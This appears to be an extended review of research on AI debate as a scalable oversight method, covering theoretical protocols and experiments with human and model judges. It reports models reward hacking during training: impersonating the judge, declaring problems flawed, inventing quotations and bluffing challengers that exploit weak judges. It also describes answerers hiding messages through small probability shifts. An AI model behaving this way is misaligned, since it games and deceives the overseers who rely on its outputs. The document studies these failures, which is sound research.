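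*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case from prime numbers, where you can prove that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. Similar tests work quickly on numbers with a thousand digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers in general.

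Now suppose Alice claims that a large number of this kind is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which, and Alice may not know either. If he picks one at random, she divides it into smaller ranges and repeats the claim.

In an argument of 1,000 steps, a challenger in Bob's position can only guess which step is false. Ten guesses will find it 1% of the time, which is no better than the judge could do alone. Changing who wins by default does not help. If the challenger loses whenever it can't locate a flaw, the obfuscated argument nearly always succeeds. If the challenger can win just by insisting that a flaw exists somewhere, it can defeat every sound argument too.

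### Making the answerer write out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring the answerer to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The honest side can then win with moderate computing power, even if its opponent's is unlimited.

Their main protocol allows for disagreement among human judges. In their example, a researcher asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. At each step that calls for human judgment, the debate proceeds as follows:

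1. The answerer commits to a probability. For example, it says there is a 75% chance that a person would call a particular study flawed.
2. The two sides produce a random number between 0 and 1. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a number, and a program adds the two and drops any whole part. If the result is 0.75 or less, the argument continues as if a person had called the study flawed. Otherwise it continues as if a person had not.
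3. The challenger accepts the step or stops the process.
4. If the challenger stops it, the judge puts that one question to people. If the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%, the answerer wins, and otherwise the challenger wins.

If the challenger never stops the process, the last step gives the result.

The random number fixes a weakness that Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018. If the answerer could choose the chance outcomes itself, it might make every step plausible but reach an almost impossible conclusion, like someone who reports that 100 coin tosses all came up heads. With the random number, neither side controls the outcome once the answerer has committed to a probability.

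Small errors can still add up. If an answerer sets each of 1,000 probabilities 0.1 percentage points too high, the errors together may change the conclusion. The theorem therefore limits how strongly the conclusion may depend on the individual judgments. If every judgment's probability shifts by at most δ, the conclusion's probability may shift by at most *K*δ, where *K* is a fixed number.

The number of human judgments needed to settle a dispute depends on *K* and not on the length of the argument. But a fixed number is not necessarily a small one. In the published protocol, the judge collects

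192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100

answers to the disputed question. With *K* = 1, that is about 20 million. The proof establishes that the cost stays the same as arguments grow longer, but its constants are no guide to a practical check.

The protocol also needs a complete argument. For a computer program, the answerer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument people can judge may be far too long for a model to produce, even if one that another AI can judge is short.

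People take part only during training. Once a model is in use, the user trusts its answer unless the challenger objects, so if the challenger has become careless, the user has no check on the answer.

### Making the answerer find the challenger's error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the answerer leave most of the argument unwritten. It deals with obfuscation by making the answerer, rather than the challenger, find an error. The answerer divides its claim into smaller claims, and the challenger estimates the probability that each is true. The answerer must then pick a claim whose estimate is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question a person can judge.

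Suppose the answerer divides the 1,000 steps into ten blocks of 100. The challenger judges that one step is false but can't tell which, so it gives each block a 10% chance of containing it. If the answerer can't find the false step either, the best it can do is pick a block and claim that 10% is too high. It will probably be right, but the challenger's estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. When they divide that block into ten, the error falls to about 1 point, and for a single step to about 0.1. The answerer's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little from its obfuscated argument.

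However, an honest answerer whose 1,000 steps are all true would gain just as little against the same estimates. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, and it rejects both arguments. This is safe but makes the method useless for such arguments, so the guarantee that an honest answerer can win covers only arguments that are stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then for a stable argument

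chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ is a small number. When all 1,000 steps must hold, ρ is 1,000. Each step could be 99.9% reliable and the conclusion still always false, if exactly one step failed every time.

The proof also requires that an honest answerer can determine whether each claim it raises is true. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any one of them. The challenger may need much more computing power than the answerer, because the bound on its work grows with 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of claims in a round. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good enough challenger exists, but the procedure that constructs it uses the right answers, so developers would have to find one by training.

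In July 2026 the paper's authors replaced their original definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

### How delicate an argument may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. If the challenger shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on the smaller claims, the answerer loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks one of those claims by a weighted random draw, and the debate continues on that claim.

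One of their examples is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the claim is in fact false, so that at most 49 support it. The challenger's chance of finding a misreported paper depends on how large a majority the answerer reported:

| What the answerer says | Minimum number of false statements | Chance that one random check finds one | Chance with ten checks |
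|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 of 66 | 26% | 96% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of 50 | 2% | 20% |
| All 1,000 steps of an argument hold | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

An answerer that reports 66 papers has to lie at least 17 times to mislead the judge, and a few random checks will probably expose it, whereas one that reports 50 may need only one lie. In either case, the challenger only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts, not where the errors are or even whether there are any. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question.

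If each round satisfies the limit ρ and there are *d* rounds, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. When an answer depends on 1,000 steps that must all hold, the challenger therefore has to know something about the steps themselves, because better rules can't make up for having no idea where to look.

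Short arguments are much less of a problem. The cleaning report's claim of 30 days rests on only two premises, clause 9 and the absence of later changes, and a challenger can check both. For long chains of mathematical reasoning, the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate suggests that answerers could supply computer-checked proofs and use debate only for claims that rest on a body of evidence.

### How much the judge has to read

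If the challenger can find the flaw, the judge has very little to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no pieces of information, that a judge must read to decide correctly. In their basic method, one debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other names a step that is wrong. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads at most

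log₂ *s* + 3

bits. Most of these spell out the number of the disputed step, and the other three are that step's result and its two inputs. The total is about 13 bits for 1,000 steps and 23 for a million. The researchers call this cross-examination too, although nobody asks the answerer a question.

They proved that this method works for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, and that a judge can't do much better when the answer depends on every part of the input. But the proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Whether limited debaters could achieve the same result is an open problem. Each step is also a single logical operation, whereas checking one step of a prose argument might require a judge to read a page of a contract.

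### When the judge is wrong

When a judge reads only one step, the result depends on the judge being right about that step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. In the caffeine example, suppose a study is sound but 75% of people would call it flawed. An answerer that predicts 75% wins the dispute. At best, the theorem guarantees the conclusion that people would have reached by judging every step, including any mistakes.

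Asking more people helps against random mistakes, but it makes the majority more likely to be wrong when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of people misread a clause in the same way, a majority vote of 101 people will be wrong about 98% of the time.

A debate can also direct the judge to the question they are most likely to get wrong. Suppose a judge would wrongly reject 10 of an argument's 1,000 true steps. A random check would pick one of those steps 1% of the time, but a dishonest challenger who knew the judge's weaknesses could pick one every time and defeat a sound argument. A judge's error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not reliably predict their error rate in a debate.

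Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that a judge might believe a false statement because it fitted what the judge already thought. They suggested using several judges, selecting or training better ones, and finding out which questions people can't judge well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) says that even trained judges make errors such as anchoring and hindsight bias, and that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors.

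The theory does not fully account for judges' errors. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether its results hold if the judge is wrong about some questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which Irving posted in May 2025, assumes that human judges may be systematically wrong and requires the procedure that consults them to be safe anyway. Wei Dai asked Irving in a comment how to decide what error rate to allow for. If designers allow for too little error, the guarantee will not cover their actual judges.

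### True statements chosen for their effect

A reliable judge may reach the right verdict and still form an impression that nobody tested. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a debater that has to establish that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so with true evidence chosen to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Because the judge is deciding only whether the bridge is safe, the debater can win without defending that suggestion.

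Holland and colleagues analysed the doubly-efficient protocol to measure this freedom. An answerer estimates each probability honestly, then shifts it slightly up to convey one hidden message or slightly down to convey another. If the true figure is 50%, the answerer might report 50.01% or 49.99%. An honest challenger has no reason to stop the process at any step, and the answerer's chance of winning hardly changes. But all the shifts are in the same direction, so the message gradually becomes clear from the transcript.

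This leak is slow. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of steps, until the whole message is known. With the protocol's published constants and *K* = 1, the analysis covers hidden shifts of less than 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* would reach 1 only after more than 5 million steps. An answerer writing prose has much more freedom because it chooses whole facts rather than fractions of a percentage point, but the analysis doesn't measure how much that choice could influence a reader.

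Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting the challenger object to the answerer's average error over a run of recent steps. Checking a run of 100 steps exposes persistent shifts about a tenth as large as the smallest that checking one step can expose, but it requires more work from the judge. This would not catch the debater in the bridge example, because every fact that debater cites is accurate.

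### Where ordinary prose falls short

All these guarantees require an answerer that commits to each step, a challenger that can check the steps or at least see how the conclusion depends on them, opposed incentives, and a judge who is reliable on small questions. An ordinary prose answer usually lacks these commitments. The cleaning report leaves out its premise that no later document changes clause 9, so a challenger has no false step to point to until it asks a question that makes the answerer state the premise. Such questions can supply some of the missing commitments, and fresh copies of the answerer can settle what its words mean. The probabilities in the 2023 protocol are harder to obtain, because models' stated confidence can be unreliable.

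Whether a challenger can check the steps depends on the subject. It can read a 15-page contract in full, but it can't check a market forecast that rests on private interviews. If it doubts such a forecast, it is in the same position as Bob with the large number.

Telling two ready-made models to disagree does not give them the incentives that the theory requires. The proofs apply to debaters that play to win, but models often give in when challenged. Under the 2018 rules, an answerer that drops a correct answer loses the debate, so the judge would accept the wrong one. Developers would have to train both models to play to win. Experimenters have mostly tested looser forms of debate, which the proofs do not cover. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, distinguishes its protocol from the theoretical ones.

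A judge can reliably say whether one line of an amendment replaces clause 9. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls the question of which of two clothing brands a company should invest in a fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Debate may not be able to break such a question into smaller ones that people judge well. A post of the same name about the work adds that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

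Suppose a report recommends a brand because ten articles praise it, but all ten repeat the same press release. Irving and colleagues proposed that one debater should summarise the evidence and the other should challenge any item in the summary. This works well when the judge can add the items up. Here the challenger could check each article and find that the report had described it correctly. The mistake is counting the articles as ten separate pieces of evidence, and to correct it the judge would have to decide how much weight to give one press release.

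## Debates before a judge, and training models for them

Most experimenters have asked a simpler question than the theorists, which is whether a judge decides more accurately after reading both sides than after reading one. A few groups have also trained models on the judge's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, to see whether the models' answers improve.

### Stories the judge could not read

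Many early experiments used reading-comprehension questions about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, as Julian Michael explains in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters could show the judge certified quotes from the story. In the consultancy comparison, the consultant's assigned answer was equally likely to be right or wrong, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, no better than guessing.

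In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with skilled human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). In 2024, Khan and colleagues got a positive result with model debaters, and it improved when they made the debaters more persuasive. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, included tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

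Hiding the story from judges probably explains much of debate's early success. Its advantage shrank when judges could read the passage, which suggests that the debaters had mainly been finding evidence for the judges. In the cleaning case, an employee who has never seen the contract learns of the amendment as soon as the challenger quotes it, but one who has read all 15 pages gains only if the challenger helps with the reasoning.

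Consultancy was also easy to beat. Suppose a model gets 74% of questions right. A judge who trusts it scores 50% if researchers assign it the wrong answer half the time, but 74% if it can defend the answer it chose itself. Some later experiments use the second setup, called open consultancy, which is harder to beat.

### When an objection helps the judge

Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal used open consultancy and hid nothing from the judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). Their tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The answerer wrote a solution, and the challenger, another copy of the same model, then said whether it agreed and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

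The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for identifying right answers and one for identifying wrong answers. This measure penalises a judge that approves everything. If 60% of the answers are right, that judge is 60% accurate, but its F1 scores are 75% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 37.5%.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Answer alone | With its author's defence (consultancy) | With the challenger's opening | Full debate |
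|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9% | 76.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1% | 61.5% | 76.1% | 77.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 73.9% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. Part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair came from instructing the judge to distrust the author's defence and work through its own check. With simpler instructions, this judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate and rejected right ones about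 as often.

A challenger can help in this way only if it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone. Being better at checking answers than at producing them isn't enough, because every debater was, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. In those pairs, the challenger classified answers no better than the judge.

Elasky and colleagues tested this by giving the same transcripts from the larger Qwen pair to a judge of the same size as the debaters. This judge scored 80.5% in consultancy, compared with 69.2% for the smaller judge, but the two scored almost the same after debate, with the larger judge at 83.7%. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the larger judge could already find most of the errors without it.

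The judge must also check the objection. Elasky and colleagues scored samples of transcripts for whether the judge had itself worked through the problem. In the successful pairs, the judge did so in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a challenger, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony. Both unsuccessful pairs had a weak challenger and a judge that checked less, so the experiment can't show how much each problem contributed to the failure.

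The checking figures cover only verdicts that turned out right. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), examines cases where the challenger was mistaken. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 87.5% when the challenger was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Questions that fool a challenger are probably harder, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the challenger's view, which a judge can do even when it writes out a check.

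The update also reports smaller gains in plain accuracy. The larger Qwen pair gained 7.6 points on code, and the Gemini and Claude pairs gained about 11 on puzzles. On a new set of mathematics problems, the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 was 75.0% when it saw only the answer, 68.2% after consultancy and 74.6% after debate. The author's unopposed defence in consultancy had misled the judge, and debate undid that harm without improving on the answer-only score.

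Rebuttals brought no measurable benefit in the main experiment. In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect in preliminary runs. These results count against cross-examination, but replies had little opportunity to help in this experiment. The judge already had the whole problem and solution, the answerer did not have to commit to a position before seeing the evidence against it, and the challenger was free to agree. One reader objected that the setup was a grader with extra steps, and the authors accepted that their debates were not adversarial.

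### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues assigned opposite sides to two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and tested whether a debate could correct a judge's mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Five experiments involved 507 people. The main result comes from 92 of them, who chose the statement they believed, read a debate about it and chose again.

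After debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four did the reverse. Another 80 non-experts questioned a single consultant that defended an assigned statement. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 switched away from it. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debate.

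The debate group improved by more than chance would easily explain, but it had started below 50%. Its final score was only 9 points above the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could produce in groups of this size. The 45 people who began with a false belief about the general subject improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more than half the time.

Carro and colleagues found that combining people's verdicts helped. They formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and weighted each person's vote by how confident that person was. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. When other participants discussed a debate together, their accuracy stayed at about 62% or 63%.

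The same kind of debate had mixed effects on models:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Carro and colleagues' evidence is more mixed than their paper's title suggests. Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of the models had probably learned the facts in training, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than the people's. The researchers also told some models to start from a false belief about the subject. Under this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These judges had instructions to answer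 from an assigned viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons, so some may have kept a false belief because they were following the first instruction.

### Rhetoric and trust

For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University instructed models to exploit their readers' weaknesses, which Carro did not do. Models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. The researchers then had one side's argument rewritten to include an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment, a logical fallacy, professional jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

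These devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one model judge and moved none the other way, so the average effect of such devices may be smaller. The 30% of readers who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

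Speaking order seemed to matter more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, so some of the 22-point gap may come from differences between the two stories in one group and the two in the other. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, although people who reason well may also be more likely to look for physical evidence.

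A judge may also trust the system too much before any argument begins. Recchia and colleagues showed 106 people GPT-4's answers to difficult questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants became more confident in the answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong. Half of them also received research questions from GPT-4 to help them test its claims, but these did not help overall.

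In a smaller preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, the model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. On these figures, neither group did better than it would have by accepting the model's answers. Full debates might do better, since these arguments never responded to each other.

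Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people and a model together did better than either alone. Its authors had suggested that cross-examining the model helped. On factual questions, however, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when they led to a right answer and 5.6 when they led to a wrong one. People may have asked more about harder questions, but they could have produced the joint improvement without detecting any of the model's errors, by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else.

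### Letting the debaters agree

Rules that force each side to keep its position may also make a judge's task harder. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that two models with different answers look for the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. After each turn, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

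They tested this on 620 expert-level questions for which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right:

| Who answers, and with what help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Weak judge after two independent defences | 57.0% |
| Weak judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, and debate did worse than showing the judge two arguments written independently. But the judge contributed very little to disagreement resolution. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The method is therefore close to a group discussion without a judge, and it has the same weakness. If one model persuades the other to accept a wrong answer, the judge sees only that they agree.

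The results also depended on the models. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 67.6% together, compared with 64.9% for Kimi alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 56.5% together, well below the 64.4% Claude reached alone. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 points better than disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, which may not be true when the answers being checked are untrusted.

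Finding the crux could still be useful if the judge is the one who decides it. In the cleaning case, the crux is whether the amendment replaces clause 9, which an employee can settle by reading two passages. An employee who learns only that both models now agree on 30 days has nothing to check.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

In all these experiments, the models were only prompted to debate, but reinforcement learning can train them to win. A model produces many responses, receives a reward for each, and gradually produces more of the kind that earned high rewards. If the reward comes from a judge with systematic weaknesses, the model may learn to exploit them instead of getting better at the task, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding a second debater for exposing the first.

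Before 2024, attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported an improvement. Their debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions like those in the early experiments. Because the answers were assigned, the training could make them more convincing but not more correct.

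Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model that wrote its own solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both roles. As the answerer it solved a problem, and as the challenger it criticised a solution by another copy of itself. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times and did not change during training. If *r* is the share of votes in favour of the answer, then

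answerer's reward = *r*

challenger's reward = 1 − *r*

If six of the eight votes accept the answer, for example, the answerer gets 0.75 and the challenger 0.25. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress. They also trained one model with no challenger and another that was rewarded for matching the right answers.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
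|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a criticism | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

Debate added 2.1 points, or about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the right answers. Without a challenger, accuracy fell after its peak even as the judge's approval kept rising. Accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a challenger, and the judge's verdicts matched the right answers more steadily. In real use, this stability matters more than a slightly higher peak, because developers who turn to a judge have no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training.

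The transcripts show some of the behavior the judge had been rewarding. Without a challenger, the answerer learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. It also learned to declare problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. In debate, the answerer did not learn to impersonate the judge, though it still took shortcuts.

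Some versions of the challenger were told to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training they rarely did, because their reward came only from rejections. Instead, they pointed out steps that the answerer really had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems. In early runs without a word limit, the challenger's criticisms grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but kept the challenger from explaining subtle errors in full. Kenton and colleagues think that a challenger will exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

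In another test, researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Adding a rebuttal by the answerer then made the judge more reliable and the answers more accurate, although it had not helped with the normal judge. The improvement came even though, with the weak judge, challengers invented quotations and answerers replied in capital letters.

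In the other test, the researchers rewarded the challenger based on the right answers, and it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong quite well. When the reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict, progress was slow. A challenger can thus classify an answer correctly and still fail to convince the judge.

### Challengers that learn to beat the judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), Wells, Velja and colleagues report a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Two copies of Qwen3-30B debated solutions to mathematics problems before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The answerer's accuracy rose during training, ending higher than that of a model trained without a challenger but lower than that of a model trained on the right answers. Over the same period, the judge rejected more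 and more correct solutions.

The challenger had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that a solution looked correct and then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the answerer could no longer respond. Using a copy of the debaters' model as the judge slowed this down but did not prevent it. The plotted results come from a single run of each arrangement, and the researchers present them as an illustration.

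Answers were able to improve while the judge was getting worse because the training compared several attempts at the same problem and favoured those that scored above the group's average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still score higher on average than wrong ones, so training still pushes the model towards them.

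This difference matters to anyone who wants to check answers. A developer who will use only the trained answerer may tolerate a judge that rejects most answers, but a company deciding whether to accept the cleaning report needs the verdict itself to be right. It would be wrong if the judge rejected a correct notice period because the challenger attacked it forcefully.

Wells and colleagues blame the problem on two features of their debates. The challenger earned its reward only by getting solutions rejected, and it had the last word. They suggest penalising it for objections that the answerer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. But the challenger in Kenton's main experiment also gained only from rejections and spoke last, and the judge's performance held up, so these two features can't be enough to produce the problem.

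Kenton and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the task. They think the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in Wells's experiment and judge them well, so it had little left to learn about mathematics. Their own problems were harder and their models more capable. Their word limit probably also mattered, because the challenger dominated when they removed it. Each turn in Wells's debates could run to 768 tokens, several times the length of the longest criticism Kenton allowed. The judge's strength probably mattered too, since the weakened judge in Kenton's experiment also accepted the challenger's bluffs. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

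### Where the results still conflict

How well the judge can find errors without help explains more of the conflicting results than any other difference between the studies. A debater can supply decisive text that the judge can't see. If the judge can see everything, a challenger helps only by pointing out what the judge would miss, and a stronger judge misses less. This may also explain why rebuttals helped Kenton's weakened judge but made no difference to the normal one or to the judges in Elasky's study.

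A judge can also be too weak to benefit. The smallest Qwen judge gained nothing, and Gemma-3-4B lost almost 25 points. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. This fits the results for their model judges, but their human judges benefited even though they presumably faced the largest gap. The human judges also began with lower accuracy than the models, most of which probably knew the facts already. A fairer comparison would use questions on which human and model judges start out equally accurate.

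It is also unclear whether the challenger needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed challenger did no better than none. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) suggests otherwise. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, then worked out which ones a judge would prefer when choosing the best of a handful. This imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model.

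Choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a challenger's criticisms reversed this, but choosing the most damaging criticisms brought no measurable further gain. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 selected problems in its main tests, too few to reveal a small benefit. Its method also can't find tricks that the model would almost never produce without training, which are the ones a trained challenger might have to counter. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, and the researchers don't know how far these patterns extend.

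The training experiments all used tasks with definite answers, so the researchers could see when the judge was going wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive or flattering arguments harder to resist when a task has no such answer. Recommending which clothing brand to invest in is one example. If a trained challenger learned to win on such a task by sounding severe, the contest between the two models would look stable to developers, and they would have no answer key to check whether the judge's decisions still tracked the truth.
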